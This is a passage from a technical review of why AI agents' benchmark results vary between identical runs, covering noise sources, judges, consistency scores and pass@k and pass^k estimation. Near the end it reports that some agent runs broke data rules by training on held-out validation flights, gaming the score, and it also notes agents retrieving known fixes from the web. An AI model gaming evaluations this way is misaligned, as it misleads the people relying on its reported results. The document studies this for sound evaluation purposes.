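Here p is the agent's chance of success on the task, and s is the probability that two trajectories separate early enough for their results to be independent. Random sampling at temperature 1 brings s close to 1 by itself. Numerical differences alone also bring it close to 1, because an agent writes so many tokens that even a small chance of changing each one is enough. With both, s is still close to 1, and the two runs still disagree 48 percent of the time. The two disagreement rates don't add up to 96 percent because two independent runs with the same chance of success disagree at most half the time.

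This explanation is an inference from the results, and Bjarnason and colleagues did not test it. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. The study improved a customer-service agent in stages and compared successive versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds. Shared seeds could have cancelled some of the luck, in which case two versions would have tended to succeed on the same attempts at a task. Within tasks, however, the correlation between the paired results was only −0.09 to 0.07, no better than pairing runs at random. The versions differed in their instructions or weights, so their runs would have diverged even on a perfectly repeatable server. Still, the result shows that starting from the same seed gave the outcomes nothing in common beyond the difficulty of the task.

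Reruns alone can therefore look like improvement or decline. When Zhang and colleagues reran an unchanged agent on tasks it had failed, its success rate rose from 46.4 to 50.8 percent. On tasks it had always solved, the rate fell from 100 to 92.9 percent.

The formula assumes that p is the same at both temperatures, but greedy decoding follows a narrower set of trajectories and may succeed more or less often on a particular task, as it evidently did for DeepSWE-preview. A split that comes after the agent has finished its repair will also change little. In addition, s can be zero. In tests on clinical agents, *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) found that greedy decoding produced identical text on repeated calls when the server handled one call at a time. With other traffic on the server, 4 of 12 sets of 20 identical calls produced more than one text. Temperature 0 can therefore remove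 the variation when the server is quiet but leave nearly all of it when the server is busy.

### Simulated users

Some tasks require the agent to talk to a customer. In benchmarks such as τ²-bench, which Zhang and colleagues used, a second language model plays the customer from a private script, with the same sampling and numerical noise as the agent. Zhang and colleagues set their simulated customer to temperature 0 and began every conversation with a fixed greeting, but the customer's first message still differed in 59 percent of same-seed pairs, before the agent had made any choice. When the first messages were identical, the results were still almost uncorrelated (0.04), so those conversations evidently diverged later.

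Making the simulated user more random seems to have little effect on agents' average success rate. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents resist attacks, ran 1,575 trials at each of three temperatures for the simulated user. The agents succeeded in 71.6 percent of trials at temperature 0, 71.9 percent at 0.5 and 73.0 percent at 1.0, differences that chance could easily produce. The success rate rose by 15 points in one domain, but a single domain has far fewer trials. These averages don't measure how much repeated trials varied, but they fit the idea that extra randomness matters little once conversations have diverged.

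A simulated customer can also make mistakes. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) had an expert review 100 conversations between agents and a simulated user, and the expert judged the user's behavior implausible in 10 of them. An agent may fail in such a case because the customer never supplied a necessary detail.

### Tools, machines and the web

To study the model's variation alone, an experimenter can give it tools that always return the same reply to the same input. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) did this with ten simulated tools for calendars, email and similar work. Real tools may reply differently to the same input. For example, an agent that builds a website may start a web server and immediately request a page. If the server needs another second, the agent gets an error message instead of the page and may begin looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

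*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) reports such start-up races in its logs, as well as commands that exceeded a 60-second limit in one run but not in another. Directory listings also showed the files in a different order, which led the agent to edit a different file first. The agents worked through 50 web projects of 20 tasks each at temperature 0, once with and once without a program that diagnoses failures. The program acts only after a first attempt has failed, so the paper treats all differences between first attempts as noise. With MiniMax M2.7, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent) passed in one run and failed in the other, and with GLM-5, 104 of 820 (12.7 percent) did.

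These percentages probably overstate the noise in a single task. An agent that fails a task twice must skip the rest of the project, so one unlucky failure can change the results of many other tasks. The diagnostic program can also affect first attempts, because it can help the agent pass an early task and so reach later ones. The comparison is cleaner in projects where the program was switched off. In one of these, the agent solved half of the tasks in one configuration and none in the other.

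Yang and colleagues conclude that the variation came from tool use, not sampling. Sampling was off, but they did not rule out numerical differences, and the early splits in the data from Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that these would have been enough to cause the variation. The logs show that tool timing can send a run in a new direction, but they can't show that the runs would have stayed together if the timing had been the same.

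#### Memory and time limits

The computer the agent works on also affects the outcome. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent performs through a command line, and varied only the available memory and processing power. Under the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its specified resources, even briefly. These stoppages and other infrastructure errors affected 5.8 percent of tasks. That share fell to 2.1 percent with three times the specified resources and to 0.5 percent with no cap.

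Success rates did not simply follow error rates. Between the strictest setting and three times the resources, the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. When the cap was then removed, errors fell by only 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4. The extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software, which uses up a small machine's memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory.

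The difference between the strictest setting and no cap was 6 points. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. A smaller gain is expected because these tasks need less memory.

While the limit stays the same, an occasional memory spike is a common cause, because every run is exposed to it. A change in the limit is a special cause. The 6-point shift is several times the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, and a company could produce it by moving its agent to a cheaper machine, without changing the model or the prompt. Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks are run. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, they led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when evaluating its models o3 and o4-mini.

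Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. They had not measured the effect, but if it is real, it weakens the case for treating server load as a common cause that leaves the average unchanged. A slow server can make an agent run out of time even if its tokens are just as good.

#### Web content

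The results of an agent with internet access depend on what it finds there. Cursor, which sells programming software, examined the successful runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. In 63 percent of them, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the code's history, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

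This comparison suggests how the web could contribute to run-to-run variation, though it doesn't measure that variation because it changes the agent's conditions. If success depends on finding a particular page, the agent may fail on a day when the page is unavailable or the search engine ranks it lower.

### Graders

For many tasks, no automated test can decide whether the agent succeeded, so another language model, called a judge, reads the trajectory and grades it. The judge may give different grades to the same trajectory, so even an agent that did the same thing every time could appear to vary.

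Ma and colleagues measured this on 258 tasks in which agents had to use both images and software tools. They graded one fixed set of trajectories three times, and separately repeated the whole process three times with new runs:

| Agent's model | Standard deviation, grading only | Standard deviation, complete reruns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 points | 1.21 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.79 points | 0.70 points |

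For Kimi 2.6, complete reruns appear to vary less than grading alone, which should not happen because reruns include the grading. Three repetitions are too few for a precise estimate. If the figures for GPT-5.4 were exact, the judge would account for about 60 percent of the variance between reruns. The safest reading is that a judge's inconsistency can be of the same order as all the other variation combined.

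A judge can also be consistently too strict or too lenient. Ma and colleagues asked three human experts to grade 100 trajectories and compared the majority verdicts with those of their usual judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude failed 12 of the 44 trajectories that the experts passed, and passed 2 of the 56 that they failed. Such strictness lowers the average score but doesn't make it vary from month to month, provided the judge stays the same.

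Replacing the judge, however, can change the score considerably. The same trajectories of an agent based on Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8 percent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, 53.5 percent with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5 percent with Qwen 3.5-397B. On a control chart, a change of judge would therefore look like a large change in the agent.

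## Which agents and tasks vary most between runs?

The scores that Bjarnason and colleagues measured moved by only a few points between rounds, but each score was an average over 500 tasks. An agent passes some tasks every time and fails others every time, so all of the variation comes from the tasks it passes only sometimes. How many there are depends on the agent, the task set and how the results are graded.

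### Steady and unstable tasks

Explyt, a company that makes a programming assistant, runs a benchmark every night to catch faults in new versions. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, describe this benchmark, which has 16 programming scenarios. A language model plays the user in each scenario, once as a relaxed person and once as an irritable one, so there are 32 test points. To measure variation, they ran one unchanged configuration five times, using the open-weight model GLM-5.1 on their own servers. Automatic checks, such as the project's own tests, determined whether each run passed:

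| Passes in five runs | Test points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Results varied between runs at 16 of the 32 points. Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in a "small set of unstable points", but that set is half the total, and the true share may be larger. An agent that passes a task 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of passing it five times in a row, so some of the 15 points that passed every time may also be unstable.

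The benchmark's overall score was much steadier. It averages the pass rate with five grades from a judge model, and over the five runs it had a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The automatic checks accounted for 60.5 percent of the variance. The overall score can be this stable even when half of the tasks are unstable, because a pass lost on one task is often offset by a pass gained on another.

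Podivilov and colleagues chose GLM-5.1 because it could finish many scenarios but was inconsistent enough to show variation, so the figure of one half is not typical of all agents.

When Yang and colleagues compared two web-development runs with MiniMax M2.7, only 11.5 percent of tasks changed result. These runs seem much steadier, but the agent failed most tasks both times, often because an earlier failure had blocked them. It passed 18.0 percent of tasks at the first attempt in one run and 16.4 percent in the other. Of the tasks it solved at least once, it solved only about half in both runs.

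The changes were also clustered within projects. First-attempt results differed between runs in 27 of the 50 projects. In one project, the agent passed seven tasks in the first run and none in the second. Yang and colleagues estimate that such chains of failures could move the overall score by 6 points with no change to the agent.

### A score for consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reduce an agent's consistency to one number. They run each of T tasks several times, find the share of successes p̂ for each task, and calculate the outcome consistency:

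```
C_out = (1/T) × [ (2p̂_1 − 1)² + (2p̂_2 − 1)² + ... + (2p̂_T − 1)² ]
```

A task that the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it passes exactly half the time contributes 0. With five runs, a split of four to one contributes 0.36 and a split of three to two contributes 0.04. By this formula, GLM-5.1's results on the 32 test points would score 0.59.

The score counts reliable failure the same as reliable success, so an agent that fails everything gets a perfect 1. Using five runs also slightly overstates an unstable agent's consistency, because five results can't split evenly. If an agent's true chance of success on a task is p, the task's average contribution from five runs is 1 − 3.2p(1−p). A task with p = 0.5 therefore scores 0.2 on average, though the agent's true consistency on it is 0.

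Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, with five runs per task. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests, such as booking changes and refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26. Dropping the flawed tasks raised accuracy considerably but did not reliably raise consistency.

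They set the temperature to 0 where they could and left reasoning models at their providers' defaults. This could make reasoning models look less consistent than older models that ran without random sampling. The effect is probably small, because temperature changed the spread very little in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of releases, but a broader reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, possibly because GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. Besides consistency, that score covers robustness to faults and rephrased instructions, and how well an agent predicts its own success.

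The research group also publishes its results online. As of June 2026, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* listed 13 agents, with outcome consistency from 0.31 to 0.77. The table shows seven of them. The last column gives the score each agent would get from the formula above if it had the same chance of success on every task.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Consistency if all tasks were equally hard |
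|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 80.8% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 78.5% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 65.4% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 59.2% | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 56.2% | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 32.1% | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The agent with 65.4 percent accuracy varies between runs almost as much as an agent with that accuracy can. Its results look as if it had roughly a two-in-three chance of passing each task. The agent with 59.2 percent accuracy mostly passes the same tasks every time and fails the same others. This difference matters a lot to a company, which could learn which requests to keep away from the second agent, while the first might fail at any of them.

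With only 26 tasks, each consistency score has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The gap between 0.65 and 0.35, for two agents with nearly equal accuracy, is harder to attribute to chance.

### Does variation fall as agents improve?

On a fixed set of pass-or-fail tasks, variation must eventually fall as the success rate approaches 100 percent, but it may rise first. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, give a simple model of a long task. Suppose the task has N checkpoints, and the agent passes each one independently with probability p. It then completes the whole task with probability p^N. With 12 checkpoints, the results are:

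| Chance of passing each checkpoint | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 54% |
| 0.99 | 89% |

As this agent improves, it goes from failing consistently to succeeding about half the time, and then to succeeding fairly consistently. Real checkpoints aren't independent. In one case that Shi and colleagues examined, an agent registered a customer under a person's name instead of the company's, which caused four later checks to fail. Dependence changes the numbers, but run-to-run variation will still rise and then fall if the chance of completing the task passes through one half as the agent improves.

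Smaller models are often more consistent, possibly because a weak agent fails the same tasks every time. The least accurate agent on the Princeton dashboard, at 32.1 percent, has the second-highest outcome consistency. Across all 13 agents, the correlation between accuracy and consistency is only about 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Without the least accurate agent, it is 0.57. The dashboard therefore gives some support to the view that more accurate agents are more consistent, but only among agents that already solve a fair share of the tasks.

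The results by difficulty also fit this explanation. Across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, most models' consistency either rose steadily or fell steadily as the tasks got harder, although Rabanser and colleagues had thought that tasks of medium difficulty might vary most. We would expect both patterns if, as tasks get harder, weak models go from succeeding occasionally to always failing, and strong models go from almost always succeeding to succeeding about half the time. Rabanser and colleagues did not test this.

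Another explanation suggested in the paper for the steadiness of small models is that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so take different paths in different runs. The paper measures how similar the paths are by comparing how often each type of action occurs and the order of the actions. Agents scored 0.82 to 0.89 on the first measure and 0.70 to 0.79 on the second, so they tend to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order.

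Across the 13 agents, the uniformity of an agent's mix of actions correlates only weakly with the consistency of its outcomes (about 0.2). The agent with the most uniform mix, at 0.89, has an outcome consistency of only 0.35. Uniformity in the order of actions correlates more strongly, at about 0.6. This is some evidence for the explanation, but the causation might run the other way. Failing runs include attempts to handle errors, so an agent with mixed results would show more varied sequences even if it had only one way to do the job.

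People also keep changing the tasks. Once agents solve nearly all of a benchmark, researchers write a harder one, and companies give better agents harder work. Agents can therefore vary less between runs on every old task while the measured variation stays about the same.

#### Partial credit

Variation between runs also depends on the grading scale. *SaaS-Bench* consists of 106 office tasks in real business software, most of which take more than 100 steps. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each completed four tasks (3.8 percent), which leaves little room for variation on a pass-or-fail scale.

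Shi and colleagues also gave credit for each checkpoint, and on this scale Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9 percent. When they ran four models three times each and kept the best score on each task, the average was about 8 points higher than for a single run. The gain would have been zero if every run of a task had earned the same credit. The gain was much larger for some models than for others.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

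A pass-or-fail grade also can't show how much successful runs differ. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this in *Identical Runs, Different Results* by running agents many times on one task scored on a continuous scale.

The agents had to improve a program that uses XGBoost, a standard method for learning from tables of data, to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. An agent could edit the code and run up to 40 experiments, checking its progress on 100,000 flights from 2006. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then scored the final program on a million 2006 flights that no agent had seen. The score, AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

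In the main study, they combined three scaffolds with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with fixed settings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data. The other 302 gave these results:

| Scaffold | Model | Average AUC | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 |
| Hermes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 |
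| OpenCode | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 |
| Hermes | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 |
| pi | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 |

The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst averages. Measurement error accounted for hardly any of this variation. The limited number of test flights added an error of about 0.0005, and training the same finished program again changed its score by about 0.0002.

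The pairings varied about equally between runs. Their standard deviations ranged from 0.0096 to 0.0125, but chance could explain most of that spread, because a standard deviation estimated from 50 runs is uncertain by about 10 percent.

GLM-5.3 scored higher on average than the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, but its scores varied about as much between runs. The average difference was 0.0091, with a 95 percent interval of 0.0066 to 0.0115. The intervals for the three scaffolds imply that the larger model's runs had standard deviations of about 0.010 to 0.012, similar to the smaller model's. The difference between the models is real, but if each were run once, the smaller one would score higher 28 percent of the time.

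The gain also differed between scaffolds. It was 0.0152 with pi, 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka treat this pattern as exploratory because they had not planned which scaffolds to compare.

The runs seem to have differed more in method than in effort. Within a pairing, runs that used more computing time tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. But all 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the allowed time carried out all 40 experiments, because they had chosen methods that needed less computing time. Costs also varied. In an earlier study with three runs per pairing, Hermes cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 for the same work with the same model.

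#### How many runs a comparison needs

Three runs of each pairing are not enough to rank them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took every possible set of three runs from one pairing and compared its average with every set of three from another pairing that used the same model. The weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. They estimate the number of runs needed with a standard approximation:

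```
runs of each = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²
```

An 80 percent chance of detecting the widest gap between two scaffolds on the same model would require 39 runs of each scaffold with GLM-5.3 and 113 with GLM-5.3 Flash. About 21 runs of each model would give the same chance of detecting the larger model's advantage.

Published rankings can rest mostly on single runs. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold on 107 planning problems, such as routing freight and scheduling staff. One result is an average of three runs, and the other 13 come from one run each. GPT-5.4 ranks first with 38 tasks passed and Claude Opus 4.6 ranks second with 37, a gap far too small to show that one agent is better.

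In another comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed 20 of the 32 easy tasks without written guidance and 15 with general guidance on planning problems. They call this result descriptive because each condition had only one run.

### Variation as a fault and as a resource

Variation between runs makes agents hard to rank, but it can help a team that needs only one good result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what would happen if a team made several attempts, rejected any that broke the rules, and kept the one that scored best on the 100,000 flights available to the agents. With three attempts instead of one, the median score on the unseen flights rose by 0.0081 (95 percent interval 0.0063 to 0.0098). With ten, it rose by 0.0136. The extra attempts helped mostly by making low scores less likely. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only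 0.0076.

Because runs produce different programs, taking the best of several attempts can substitute for using a better model. The best of three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash had a median of 0.7473, compared with 0.7482 for a single attempt with GLM-5.3. At list prices, ignoring discounts for repeated input, three attempts with the smaller model cost about $1.90 and one with the larger model cost about $9.50.

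However, keeping the best result works only if the team can recognise it. In this task, scores on the flights available to the agents ranked the runs of a pairing in almost the same order as scores on the unseen flights did, but few tasks have such a good test.

Picking the highest-scoring run also favours cheating. The seven highest scores in the main study all came from the ten runs that broke the data rules. Five of those ten had trained on the flights reserved for checking progress, and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. A team that picked the top score without reading the code would very probably have picked a run that broke them.

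A control chart of individual runs would have flagged all five, because they are more than three standard deviations above the average of the honest runs for every pairing. Results that look too good are therefore worth investigating, as well as those that look too bad. Nobody had changed the agents, though, so occasionally breaking the rules was part of their ordinary behaviour.

The gains were also partly specific to 2006. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on a million flights from 2007, the standard deviation between runs fell to 0.0060 and the benefit of keeping the best of three fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. The average improvement over the original program fell by two thirds, and 33 of the 446 honest runs from the second and third studies now did worse than the original. Much of the difference between good and bad runs came from how well their programs suited a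 particular year.

Tasks like those in τ-bench rarely allow extra attempts. An airline can't process a refund three times and keep the best result, and a customer who is refused may know someone whose identical request was granted. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ask for more reliability from agents that act alone than from those whose work a person checks first. They also point out that an agent that takes different paths on different runs is harder to audit, even when it reaches the right result. For open-ended creative work, though, they would let people leave paths out of the consistency score.

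## What do pass@k and pass^k measure?

Researchers have one metric for a team that can keep the best of several attempts and another for a company that needs the same request to succeed every time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averages over the tasks in a benchmark. If an agent succeeds on a given task with probability p, independently in each run, then for that task:

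```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

With p = 0.7, pass@5 is 99.8 percent and pass^5 is 16.8 percent. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate, which is why many papers call that rate pass@1.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, made pass@k standard. The model wrote short Python functions for 164 problems, and automated tests checked them. It solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one sample each, and 70.2 percent when a problem counted as solved if any of its 100 samples passed.

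Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is equivalent to having an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. In their experiments, a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one sample and 77.5 percent when the tests were used to pick from 100 samples. When they instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, it solved 44.5 percent.

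Comparing pass@1 with pass@k can also show what kind of improvement an agent has made. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on office tasks. Training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant at k = 5 and had almost vanished at k = 20. The trained model evidently succeeded more often on tasks that the original could already solve occasionally, but could solve few new ones.

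### Estimating the metrics from n runs

We don't know p, so we have to estimate both metrics from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs of a task and we want to estimate pass^5. We can take every set of five runs from the ten and find the share of sets in which all five succeeded. There are 252 such sets, and 21 contain only successes, so the estimate is 21/252, or 8.3 percent. This method is better than calculating 0.7^5, or 16.8 percent, which is a biased estimate.

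In general, with c successes in n runs, and with C(a, b) standing for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

```
estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

The second formula subtracts from 1 the share of sets in which every run failed. To score a benchmark, we calculate the estimate for each task and average the results.

The method is unbiased because any five different runs are five independent attempts, which all succeed with probability p^5. Averaging over 252 sets doesn't change that expected value, even though the sets overlap. Raising 7/10 to the fifth power is equivalent to drawing five runs *with* replacement, so one lucky run can count several times. The two methods give these estimates of pass^5 from ten runs:

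| Successes in ten runs | Sets of five different runs | (c/10)^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| 7 | 8.3% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 22.2% | 32.8% |
| 9 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The method that gives 8.3 percent is preferable because it is correct on average. An agent with p = 0.7 has a pass^5 of 16.8 percent, but it won't always succeed exactly seven times in ten. Over many repetitions of the ten runs, its estimates in the middle column would average 16.8 percent, while those in the right-hand column would average 24.0 percent. Neither estimate is precise for a single task, but averaging over a benchmark's many tasks reduces the random error but not the bias.

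The bias can be large enough to matter in published results. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on their Thinkingbox benchmark, with 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. They calculated pass^20 by the simpler formula, which gives GPT-5.2 a score of 11.75 percent, although the model passed all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7 percent. The simpler formula gives a task with 19 successes a credit of 36 percent, when it should get none.

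### τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark built at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. They argued that pass@k suits programming, where tests can find the one good answer, but that customer service needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time.

The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer and must follow the company's written policy while using tools to look up and change records. At the end, a program compares the database with the only correct final state. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so the customer worded the same request differently from run to run.

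In their first results, GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in 61.2 percent of retail runs and 35.2 percent of airline runs. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25 percent.

Sierra has extended the benchmark twice. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools and the agent must guide the customer through using them. τ³-bench, which Sierra released in March 2026, added spoken conversations, tasks in which the agent must search a large collection of company documents, and corrections that users contributed to older tasks.

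Sierra reported that by April 2026 the best text models succeeded in about 85 percent of runs on the customer-service tasks, and the best voice agent in 67 percent, up from 30 percent in August 2025. The document tasks are harder. On τ-Banking, which simulates a financial company's customer support, Sierra reported about 63 points of headroom, so the best agent succeeded in about 37 percent of runs. These are all single-run success rates, and Thinkingbox is a better source for recent values of pass^k.

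### Why the average success rate is not enough

Two agents that both succeed in 80 percent of runs can have very different pass^8 scores. If the first has an 80 percent chance on every task, its pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17 percent. If the second always solves 80 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is 80 percent.

These are the two extremes. For a given average success rate, pass^k can't fall below that rate raised to the power k, and it can't exceed the rate itself. Its position between them depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. (For k = 2, the distance from the lower extreme is exactly the variance of p between tasks.) In the table, the last column shows the lower extreme:

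| Agent | Benchmark | pass@1 | k | pass^k | pass^k if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | τ-bench retail, 2024 | 61.2% | 8 | under 25% | 2.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | Thinkingbox | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | under 0.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Thinkingbox | 58.3% | 20 | 46.9% | under 0.1% |
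| Claude Opus 5 | Thinkingbox | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | under 0.1% |

Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same success rate, but Astra's pass^20 is 29 points higher. Claude Opus 5 is 8 points ahead of Astra on single runs but less than 1 point ahead on pass^20. The biased formula makes the Thinkingbox values somewhat too high, but this bias can't explain the 29-point gap.

People usually, and rightly, cite GPT-4o's fall on the retail tasks from a pass^1 of 61 percent to a pass^8 below 25 percent as evidence of inconsistency. But if all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only 2 percent, so much of its success came from tasks that it solved nearly every time.

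DeepSWE-preview shows the same pattern in the 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues. Its pass@5 is 52.9 percent, whereas an agent with a 34.4 percent chance of success on every task would reach 88 percent. In five runs of each task, DeepSWE-preview fails every time on 47 percent of tasks, succeeds every time on 15.5 percent, and has mixed results on 37 percent.

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k a pessimistic one. Neither metric gives the range of scores to expect from an ordinary round, so these terms could mislead someone drawing a control chart. DeepSWE-preview's ten rounds all scored between 31.6 and 37.0 percent. To score 15.5 percent, the agent would have to fail almost every unstable task in the same round.

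### Are the runs independent?

Both metrics assume that one run doesn't affect the next. An experimenter can break this assumption by accident, for example by not undoing one run's change to a customer record before starting the next. Li and colleagues therefore reset the database and open a separate tool session for each run.

Changing conditions are harder to rule out. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 90 percent of the time on quiet days and 50 percent of the time on busy days, and half of all days are busy. Its average success rate is 70 percent, and five runs on five randomly chosen days will all succeed 17 percent of the time. If all five runs are on the same day, they will all succeed 31 percent of the time on average, because they share that day's conditions. Many experimenters run all their repetitions close together, so their pass^k may be too high for an agent that works throughout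 the year.

### The simulated user

In τ-bench, some of the variation comes from the simulated customer. Yao and colleagues list several ways the customer can cause a failure. For example, in one conversation a customer wanted a less bright lamp and accepted the agent's wrong recommendation without checking it. Arguably, pass^k then measures the customer's consistency along with the agent's.

Yao and colleagues reply that real customers also make mistakes and that the agent should be able to handle them. This is a good reply if the simulated customer makes roughly the same mistakes as real ones. Barres and Dong tried to improve the simulation by limiting the customer to the tools and information that the situation provides.

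Results are comparable only when the same model plays the customer, because even a realistic customer is part of the measuring instrument. The original τ-bench used a GPT-4 model from 2023, whereas *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training smaller models, ran τ²-bench with Claude Opus 4.6 in that role. Replacing the customer model, like replacing a judge, is a special cause of variation.

### How many runs a large k needs

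The estimate of pass^k becomes very coarse when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and has an estimated pass^8 of 2.2 percent. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20 percent, and two more to 100 percent. If the agent's true chance of success is 80 percent, its true pass^8 is 17 percent, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points with 10 runs and 18 with 20 runs.

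Averaging over 100 such tasks, with ten runs each, reduces the standard deviation of pass^8 to 3 points. The average success rate over the same 1,000 runs would have a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, so pass^8 is noisier to monitor.

Large k is therefore expensive. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long healthcare tasks, uses k = 3 and three runs per task to keep the cost manageable, and still needs 6,750 runs for 30 combinations of model and scaffold on 75 tasks. Twenty runs of each task would take 45,000. With only three runs, each task's pass^3 score is either 0 or 1, and an agent's overall pass^3 can vary between reruns with a standard deviation of up to 5.8 points.

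A perfect record doesn't prove perfect reliability. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for the variance of the pass^k estimate, but it depends on p, the agent's true chance of success on the task. If we substitute the observed success rate for p, the formula gives a variance of zero for a task with 20 successes in 20 runs, but an agent with a 90 percent chance of success would produce that record 12 percent of the time.

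### Wrongly graded tasks

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that the 24 of 50 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out have faults such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. A task whose grader rejects every correct answer lowers pass@1 and pass^8 by the same amount. If the grader accepts only one of two equally good answers, a perfect agent might pass half the time. The task's pass@1 would then be 50 percent, but its pass^8 would be only 0.4 percent.

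The airline set probably contains faults of both kinds. If all 24 tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 52 percent, but the most accurate agent on Princeton's list scores 58.8 percent.

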